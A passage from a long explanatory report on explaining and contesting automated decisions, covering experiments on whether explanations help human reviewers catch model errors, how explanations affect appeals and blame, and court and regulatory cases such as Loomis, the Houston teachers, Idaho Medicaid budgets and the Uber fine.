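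They also report that the technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It works on a more readable replacement for parts of the model, so it is an approximation whose faithfulness needs checking. Karvonen and Marks used a narrower technique, finding and neutralising the internal directions that correspond to race and gender. This typically reduced the difference in interview rates to below 1%. But they had to know in advance which characteristics to look for, and the technique made the model fairer without explaining its earlier rejections to candidates.

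These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. A bank can test its own model. If the model advises refusal and its stated reason is short employment, an employee can submit the same file with ten years in the job and see whether the advice changes. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so she would have to submit both versions repeatedly and compare how often the model advises refusal for each.

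## What people do with explanations

A loan officer may have a few minutes to accept or overrule a model's recommendation, with an explanation to consult. The applicant sees an explanation only after being refused. Lawmakers hope that explanations will help the officer catch mistakes before they hurt anybody, and help the applicant challenge any that the officer misses. Researchers have tested whether explanations help officers much more thoroughly than whether they help applicants.

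### Whether reviewers catch more errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea that someone who understands how a model works should be better at noticing when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into groups. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Another group had no model. Every version predicted the same price for typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour between people using different versions had to come from how the model was presented.

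People who saw only two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, even though following them more closely would have improved their own accuracy.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however odd the combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The result was the same when the experiment was repeated with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

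Information overload seems to be why people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. The weights probably drew their attention away from the apartment they were pricing. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

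Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Six came with a model's predictions, and in three of those the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

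| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when heat maps were shown, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a gain at the top of that range would have recovered less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

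The explanations do not seem to have failed because they were unfaithful. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could therefore see evidence that the model was using the patient's age, but this did not restore their accuracy.

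### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly confirmed that explanations add little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People who had a model's predictions and explanations outperformed people with no model by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people with only the predictions by just 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would beat a random person with only the predictions about 52.5% of the time. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect of adding explanations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Counterfactual explanations did no better than other kinds.

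Specialists, too, seem to gain little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the difference from predictions alone was not statistically significant.

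Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for oversight, because a reviewer can improve it by following the model more often when it is right, without catching any more errors. This is roughly what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where written explanations increased the share of advice that people handled correctly by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. With or without explanations, people failed to override about three in five wrong recommendations. They overrode 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

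Explanations can also cause over-reliance, meaning that people follow advice they should have rejected. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a model's prediction were fairly good at telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Adding explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so accuracy did not improve.

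*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that this happens because an explanation gives reviewers the model's account of the problem, and they then look for evidence that fits it. A loan officer who reads that short employment caused the refusal will probably check the employment dates, but may never notice that somebody typed in the wrong debt ratio. Asking reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance, which fits the third apartment experiment.

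### When explanations do help

Some experiments have found clear benefits from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting electronic products for defects did better with explanations and were no slower, taking about four and a half seconds an image. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) found an improvement among 4,302 laypeople who classified reports as normal or abnormal. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in parole decisions from explanations that directly address fairness.

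The most likely reason for the mixed results, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is that an explanation improves a decision when it helps a person check the answer. If a model highlights a scratch on a circuit board, the inspector can look to see whether it is there. A radiology report already contains the findings in words. A loan officer can't check a refusal in the same way, because nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay, but he can check a recorded income against a payslip. Explanations should therefore help reviewers more with faulty inputs than with faulty weights, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues also recommended using them for faulty inputs.

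Practice may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies to see whether people and AI together did better than whichever did better alone. When people got explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, only 10 of the 74 gave any feedback, and the typical study lasted about 30 decisions, so laboratory results may underestimate how well experienced reviewers do.

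Reviewers often cannot learn from the mistakes that hurt decision subjects most. A loan officer can eventually find out which approved borrowers defaulted, but an applicant he wrongly refused never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. The same is true of a job candidate who is wrongly rejected.

### Human review as a legal safeguard

Many laws depend on a human reviewer. The GDPR entitles people to human intervention in many automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, interpret their output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Legislators have postponed this provision to December 2027. In American healthcare, the Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University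 of Michigan.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way that policies on human oversight require. He thought these policies could even do harm, because having a human in the process makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Experiments since then largely support his view, even when reviewers are given explanations meant to help them oversee the algorithm.

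California exempts decisions that have a qualified human reviewer, and an employer could meet that condition with a reviewer who catches very few errors. Its job applicants would then lose the right to ask how the system had treated them, without anyone having measured how well the human review protects them instead. The clinicians in the hospital experiment considered the predictions and were free to ignore them, and their accuracy still fell by 11 points.

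This evidence is a reason not to treat a reviewer's presence as proof of control, but it doesn't justify removing reviewers. Overriding 40% of wrong recommendations is much better than overriding none, as long as the reviewer doesn't also override too many correct ones, and a person can consider facts that the model never receives. A regulator could test reviewers by asking a lender to slip files with known errors into its officers' normal work and report how many they catch, which is close to what Jabbour and colleagues did.

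Asking the officers whether explanations help would be a poor substitute for measuring the effect on their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions significantly, but adding simple explanations had no further effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their choices. A study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), found a similar gap. One type of explanation increased people's reported trust in the system, but no type made that trust more appropriate.

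### What decision subjects want explanations for

People affected by decisions have other uses for an explanation. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for credit scoring, screening job applicants, diagnosing strokes and law enforcement, and chose between more accurate systems and more transparent ones.

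Participants wanted explanations so that they could find errors, appeal, and do better next time. A British participant thought that a rejected job applicant should learn which criteria she had not met. Some saw explanations as a way to expose discrimination, and others as a matter of respect. Being told that a system was right 95% of the time did not reassure people who imagined themselves in the other 5%. One German participant compared the risk to poker, where even the best hand can lose. Others worried that if every institution used the same system, anyone it rejected would have nowhere else to go.

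Participants saw little need for an explanation when the facts were plain, as when a camera catches a driver running a red light. One American, who doubted they would understand an explanation, preferred the most accurate system, provided they could still appeal and discuss the result with someone. People also valued what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria, which an explanation can't provide. If the refused applicant had changed jobs to be near a sick parent, she would need a person who could take that into account. Even a perfect explanation of the formula would only show her that it ignored her reason for changing jobs.

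The workshops lasted three hours each, the scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers sometimes exaggerated the loss of accuracy to start a discussion, so the results are better evidence of the range of people's reasons than of how common each reason is. But they are consistent with earlier research on fair procedures. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), that research attributes much of a procedure's value to the voice and recourse it gives people over their own case.

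Two of the American participants disagreed about how an explanation affects an appeal. One called it "the foundation which you base your appeal on". The other pointed out that somebody who gets an explanation may realise there is no reason to appeal.

### When fewer people appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin have measured this second effect. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without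 an explanation, 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the specific one.

A court might welcome fewer appeals, because hopeless ones take everybody's time and money, but a drop in the average intention to appeal doesn't show who changed their minds. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 30% of each group appeal when they get no explanation. Two explanations could each halve the number of appeals while discouraging different people.

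| Explanation | Appeals by people wrongly refused | Appeals by people rightly refused | Total | Share with good grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |
| Informative | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Merely reassuring | 15 | 135 | 150 | 10% |

The informative explanation doubles the number of mistakes that come to light, while the reassuring one halves it. Anyone who counted only the appeals would think the two were equally good. The share of appeals that succeed would help to distinguish them, if reviewers can recognise a mistake.

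Two details of the Dublin results suggest that much of the explanations' effect came from reassurance. A person cannot learn from a general account of how an AI system works whether it made a mistake in her case, yet such an account reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 for the specific explanation. Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship, and a polite, well-written explanation could produce that feeling even if it was false. However, the rulings were imaginary, and the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale in every group. Real litigants with money or their liberty at stake may be harder to reassure.

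Whether fewer appeals are a loss depends partly on what appeals are for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes their value in correcting errors from their value in respecting the dignity of the person who contests a ruling. A person who decides not to appeal because she understands the reasons and finds them sound loses neither. But if she drops a good case because the decision letter was considerate, the error goes uncorrected, and she has hardly been treated as able to judge the matter for herself.

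When someone abandons an appeal, other people lose something too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that when a court orders an agency to improve an algorithm, the improvement reaches every case the system handles. One abandoned appeal can therefore leave the same mistake in thousands of files. In Bovens's terms, the appeal often brings the forum into action, and without it nobody questions the decision-maker.

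The wording of the letter could reduce this risk. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes hypothetical decisions that tell each person what evidence she would need to win an appeal, which AI could write at little expense. For the refused loan, the letter could list the three recorded inputs and add that a payslip or bank statement showing different figures would reopen the case. That would encourage applicants to appeal if the recorded figures were wrong and discourage them if the figures were right. Researchers could test this by giving people a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions and comparing who appeals.

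### Who gets the blame

An explanation may also affect whom people hold responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can draw blame away from the companies that build these systems. People assign blame partly based on the reasons behind an action, so a system whose decisions come with reasons starts to look as if it acted on them. An explanation can also make a system seem more capable, and people tend to put more blame on those who could have prevented the harm.

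Blame can also shift to the decision subject. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that a debt ratio of 0.4 would have been enough. This is true and possibly useful, but it presents the refusal as a result of her debts. She and her friends may discuss how she should have managed her money and never ask why the lender gave debt a weight of 5. Lima and colleagues think a company could exploit this deliberately, since it chooses what the explanation mentions. They see a similar danger in discrimination cases under American labour law, where the victim bears the burden of proof. An explanation may seem to help her prove her case, but it leaves the responsibility with someone who neither controls nor understands the system.

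The evidence for this argument is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. This shows that people will blame software, but not that an explanation makes them blame it more. They also cite research finding that good reasons reduced blame and bad reasons increased it, so the effect of an explanation may depend heavily on its content. The Dublin study is slight evidence against the argument. One of its researchers, Marius Claudy, thinks the explanations signalled that the court respected people's need to understand, which would mean that participants still saw an institution behind the software. But the study measured trust, and someone who trusts a court may still blame the wrong party when a ruling is mistaken.

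Regulation B places its duty on the creditor, whatever the applicant thinks of the software. Lima and colleagues argue that public opinion still matters, because lawmakers pay attention to what people believe and rules far from public opinion tend to have little effect in practice. Misplaced blame also does more immediate harm, since an applicant who blames herself is unlikely to complain to anyone.

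Their remedies include strict regulation, testing explanations on the people who will receive them, and preferring interpretable models, which keep attention on their designers' choices. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) recommends telling people what a system is for and which norms and values guide its use, as well as how it processes their data. A letter that said who set the threshold at 5, and why, would be harder to interpret as the software's verdict or the applicant's failing.

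The reviewer is also likely to be blamed. Lima and colleagues note that people who use these systems may absorb responsibility from the designers because they are closest to the harm. A clinician who accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a visible warning in the heat map would look careless in hindsight, but the hospital experiment suggests that many of her colleagues would have missed it too. A court deciding whether she was negligent would need to know how often reviewers notice such a warning, and the hospital that put her in that position is better placed than she is to find out.

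## Contesting a decision before a court or regulator

Someone who challenges an automated decision has to persuade a person or body that can change it. The five cases below concern a prison sentence, the dismissal of teachers, cuts in disability support, rejected job applications and suspended drivers. The man facing prison lost outright. The others all won something, although Uber is appealing against its fine in the drivers' case.

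### Two secret scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing put him at high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, and imposed two consecutive sentences with a total of six years in prison.

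Loomis could see his scores and his answers to 21 questions, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). He could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its developer treated that as a trade secret. The two sides could not agree on whether COMPAS only compared men with other men, as the state thought, or counted being male as a risk factor, as Loomis thought.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and argue that the scores were wrong, and that he had seen everything the judge had. Above all, the scores had not been decisive. The judge said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without them, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. The court restricted future use by requiring judges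 to give independent reasons for a sentence and reports to warn them that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin.

Loomis could have used a list of the answers entered into COMPAS to challenge a wrong arrest count, but not to show that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight.

A year later, a Texas court took the secrecy of a score more seriously. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared their students' progress in standardised tests with the state average. The district had made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and it aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but not the code or the data on other teachers' students. The district did not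 have the code either, and it never audited the scores.

The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district accepted that mistakes could happen but would not correct them promptly. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might also change everyone else's results.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the federal court let the teachers go ahead with their claim that this procedure was unfair. It relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test and could not have their urine samples retested, because the samples no longer existed. The court reasoned that the teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores for themselves. It did not order SAS to reveal anything. In response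 to the trade secret argument, it said the district should drop the policy and leave the secrets alone.

The teachers lost every other claim, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. The constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", so the court did not have to decide whether the software measured good teaching. The district settled in October 2017, before the court reached a final judgment on the surviving claim, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The district agreed to stop using the method, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*.

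The two courts probably disagreed mainly because Houston had built its dismissal policy around the scores, whereas the Wisconsin judge had reasons for his sentence besides the score. The distinction makes legal sense, but it depends on decision-makers knowing what influenced them. The intensive care doctors in the prescribing experiment were bad at this, and a judge who sincerely says afterwards that a score made no difference may also be mistaken.

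### What disclosure uncovered in Idaho

Idaho sets a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who receives Medicaid support at home instead of in an institution. An assessor fills in a form about the person's needs, and a program calculates the budget from the answers. For one woman, K.C., the program started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made similar adjustments for the rest of the form. This model is about as easy to read as the loan formula.

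When Idaho cut people's support in 2011, it refused to disclose the formula used to set their budgets and called it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them in court. A federal judge stopped the cuts because the notices did not explain them, and he ordered the state to release the documents behind the budgets. He rejected a later version of the notice because people could learn from it only that several factors might have affected their budget, not which ones had.

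The documents turned out to matter more than any notice could. The decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes what the plaintiffs found:

- The state had started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. One of the remaining records gave a participant a budget of $24 million.
- In the end, the software could use only 733 records to build the tool.
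- A state official estimated that the tool gave about 15% of people a budget that might be too low for their needs, but the state had never checked how many people this happened to.
- While the state still offered a human review of the program's figure, 62% of budgets went up after review.

The judge held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. He ordered the state to develop more safeguards.

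A perfect explanation of K.C.'s budget would have shown that her age reduced it by $3,190.68, but not that this figure came from a fifth of the records the state began with. Hardly anyone could have obtained that evidence to contest a single budget. It took more than four years and a class action on behalf of about 3,600 people, and the court awarded their lawyers $400,234 in fees during the case.

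### Winning without seeing the model

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, did not need a model's weights in its case against iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes how the agency compared results across applicants and showed that the hiring software systematically filtered out older people. The agency's complaint also described an applicant whom the company rejected, then invited to an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023, so no court ruled on the evidence.

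The Uber case depended even less on how an algorithm worked. Complaints from 171 French drivers went to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers they flagged for possible fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for making these decisions without any human involvement, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits in principle, and for not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

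Neither finding depends on whether a particular driver had committed fraud. The drivers therefore did not have to prove that the software was wrong about them, but the fine does not show that they were innocent. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*. Uber's appeal is pending, and a court could reduce or annul the fine.

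### What 168 cases have in common

Five cases chosen for their detail cannot show what usually happens. Stewart collected 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025 and classified them by how much evidence the challenger obtained. Full access meant the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs, or patterns in aggregate data, without the inputs or the logic. A challenge succeeded if it led to a favourable judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000. Forty-eight challenges were still under way, which left 120.

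| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Any access | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The one success without access came from politics. California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in 2021 after a public outcry.

The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, 94% of those given a detailed explanation won, as did 94% of those given none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because nearly everyone with access won, which left almost no room for a good explanation to improve the result. The study also cannot show whether an explanation helped anyone notice the problem and decide to sue.

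The six claims that failed with full access were all against online platforms. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, an American statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. However, one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, was decided on the scope of an anti-terrorism law. Stewart concludes that a challenger must first obtain the evidence and then find a law that recognises the claim. The second requirement is real, but these cases are a poor test of the first because courts dismissed them on the complaints alone, before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. "Full access" therefore overstates what these plaintiffs could see.

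Stewart acknowledges the main weaknesses. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and claimants with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, so he does not claim that access causes success. He also did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his rating of access matched in 94% of them, but someone else might have coded them differently.

The list of cases raises further doubts. In some cases, the challenger's success consisted of gaining access. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure of the source code of DNA analysis software, and the case counts as both full access and a success. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment counts the same way, although it did not itself give CK any evidence. Some challengers without access lost for unrelated reasons, including Uber and Lyft drivers whose claims ended because of arbitration clauses. The number of losses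 without access is also uncertain, since it is 10 in the main table, 12 in another and 13 in the full list. Loomis is counted among them, although he had his scores and his answers, which seems to meet the definition of partial access.

None of this would eliminate a gap between 93% and 9%. The study is good evidence that people who win nearly always have something to show the court, but much weaker evidence that the losers would have won with access.

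### Five points of failure

Stewart's list of the ways a challenge can fail is more useful than his percentages, because each failure needs a different remedy.

1. **Opacity.** The person does not know why the decision went against her. Idaho's first notices are an example, and most laws on explanation address this problem.
2. **Explanation without evidence.** She knows the reason but cannot check it, like the teachers in Houston.
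3. **Evidence without a forum.** She can show a mistake, but nobody has to hear her. A website might remove her post and offer no appeal.
4. **A forum without standards.** Reviewers can decide as they like. Idaho's reviewers could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, and the state later had to put in writing what people needed to show, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.
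5. **Standards without remedies.** She wins and nothing changes. Hearing officers in Idaho could send a case back but had no power to change a budget.

Idaho had at least three of these problems at once, so solving only the first would have given people a clear explanation of a budget they still could not get changed.

### Which challenges a counterfactual can support

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines how well a counterfactual, the form of explanation that the CJEU suggested for CK, helps a person contest a decision. It defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes this from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and from recourse, which means getting a better decision next time.

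Huang and Grote also distinguish between enough evidence to trigger a review and enough to overturn the decision. They require only the first, which is sensible because a person outside the organisation can rarely prove an error before anyone has investigated it. They then consider three kinds of challenge.

The counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to demand a review for discrimination. Other counterfactuals need supporting evidence. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, faced hiring software that used a personality test. A counterfactual could establish that a better test result would have got him an interview. To contest a rejection, he would also have to show that his illness had lowered the result and that the illness did not affect his work.

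An ordinary counterfactual search is also unlikely to produce the statement a claimant needs. Advice about the next application should mention things a person can change, such as experience, whereas a discrimination claim usually concerns things they cannot, such as race or age. The search may have to change several characteristics at once, because a model might reject a black woman and accept her only if both her race and her sex were different. With six such characteristics, each with two values, there are 63 combinations to test.

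A model can apply a general pattern to someone it does not fit. Suppose a model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern may be reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But the man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see the problem.

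A counterfactual explanation may not reveal that a decision was based on wrong data. For example, a bank might refuse a mortgage because it recorded the applicant's debt ratio incorrectly. She can spot the mistake if the explanation states the ratio she needed, since her real ratio is already low enough, but not if it mentions only her income. Huang and Grote recommend instead showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

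This could easily happen to the refused loan applicant. If her real debt ratio is 0.4, she would spot the error at once if the lender told her that a debt ratio of 0.4 would have been enough. But with the distance measure used earlier, the nearest change was another year in her job. The lender would send her that counterfactual in good faith, and she would probably wait a year for a loan she was already entitled to.

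### Letting people query the system

Huang and Grote conclude that people should be able to test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. Stewart makes a similar, more detailed proposal. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model used in her case. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her record and see the score for each one. If the organisation had not kept that version of the model, there would be a legal presumption in her favour.

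A person affected by a decision could appeal if changing a detail that should not matter reversed the decision or moved their ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The organisation would then have to justify the difference. In Stewart's example, an employer rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

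This means the organisation no longer chooses the question, a condition Bordt and colleagues considered essential. But someone still has to decide which changes should not affect the result. When Maria also replaces two older technologies on her CV with two newer ones, her score rises to 0.69, but an employer could fairly answer that these are different skills. Stewart accepts that such questions need a human adjudicator.

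Stewart suggests that about 8% of alterations would move a ranking by at least 20 points, and about 40% by at least 10. Even at 8%, a standard set of 15 alterations would give about 71% of people at least one ground for appeal if the results were independent. The results would probably be correlated, which would lower the figure, but a regulator should measure by how much before choosing a threshold.

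Applicants might use the queries to game the system by learning what to put on the next form. Stewart argues that 50 queries reveal very little about a model with dozens of inputs. He also points out that housing campaigners in the United States have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without much gaming. The comparison is imperfect because those testers are trained and do not want the flat. But if a lender checks payslips, knowing that income matters does little to help an applicant who lies about it. Fraud detection is different, and there Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the queries.

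Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. A regulator could catch this by submitting unannounced applications to the live system and comparing the results with those from the test version.

Stewart expects the testing system to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deployment. He bases this on what companies spend handling credit report disputes ($5 to $10 each) and requests for personal data (€15 to €50). Running a model 50 times is cheap for most lenders, but paying somebody to decide whether "25 years' experience" and "extensive experience" mean the same thing for a particular job is expensive. Stewart's comparison with data requests leaves out that expense.

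The costs would have been prohibitive in Houston. A teacher's score depended on the results of students across the district and the state. The district could not change one teacher's data without rerunning the whole analysis, so fifty queries might have required fifty reruns.

**Trade secrets.** Queries don't reveal a model's code, but the simplest models are the easiest to work out from their answers. The refused applicant already knows that her record scores 4, so she can find all three weights in the loan formula with three queries, changing one input at a time. A large model is harder for one person to reconstruct, but if each applicant were allowed 50 queries, a thousand applicants could pool 50,000. Huang and Grote add that queries can sometimes expose sensitive information about people, which is another reason for a limit. But a limit of 50 would be too low to test all 63 combinations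 of six characteristics.

The proposal still seems worth trying for high-stakes decisions made by a model that evaluates each record separately. The lender in the example would lose little by revealing three weights, and the iTutorGroup applicant found evidence of age discrimination by changing only the birth date on an application.

### What the refused applicant can challenge

Suppose the lender tells the applicant which three inputs it used, the values it recorded for her and the formula. That is far more information than most borrowers get, but it supports some challenges much better than others.

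| Her challenge | What the explanation gives her | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The lender recorded her debt wrongly | The recorded figure, which she can compare with the true one | A bank statement |
| The lender miscalculated her score | Everything, if the formula is the one it really used | Otherwise, a rerun of the model that refused her |
| The lender used information it may not use | Proof, if the explanation names the input | If it does not, a complete list of inputs |
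| Counting years in the job disadvantages women | A reason to suspect it | Results for male and female applicants |
| A similar applicant got the loan | Very little | That applicant's record and result |
| The formula misjudges her in particular | The pattern that counted against her | Facts it ignores, such as a move to a more secure job |
| A weight of 5 for debt is too high | The weight | Repayment data, and a law that lets her object |
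| No human being reviewed the refusal | Nothing | The lender's internal records |

She can win the first challenge with papers she has at home. If her true ratio is 0.4, those papers both trigger the review and overturn the refusal. Queries would help with the second and third challenges, but not with the claim about women, because sex is not an input and so she cannot change it in a query.

The challenge to the weight is probably the hardest. The Houston teachers lost a similar argument against a public employer, although the court let them pursue their claim that nobody could check their scores. The applicant cannot use that claim, because the constitutional right to due process binds public bodies, not private companies like her lender. She would have to rely on credit, data protection or discrimination law. A discrimination claim would require the results of hundreds of other applicants,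 which the lender holds.

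## Testing how well the system performs

The results of other applicants are performance evidence, meaning measurements of how often a system errs, how badly and for whom. Evaluators produce this evidence by comparing many of the system's outputs with what later happened. They don't have to understand the model, so the same test works on a scorecard and on a neural network with a billion weights.

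### How a test works

A developer normally sets aside some of the records, perhaps a fifth, trains the model on the rest and then counts its errors on the records set aside. Without this step, a model could do well by memorising its training data. The test can still overstate the model's accuracy. In the heart attack survey described earlier, two inputs revealed part of the answer in both the training and test records.

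Held-out records usually come from the same place and period as the training data, so testing on them shows little about how well the model will work elsewhere. A hospital or bank that buys a model has to test it on its own cases, which researchers call external validation. Epic, an American maker of patient-record software, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model had a 76 to 83% chance of ranking a random patient who developed sepsis above a random patient who did not, compared with 50% for random guessing.

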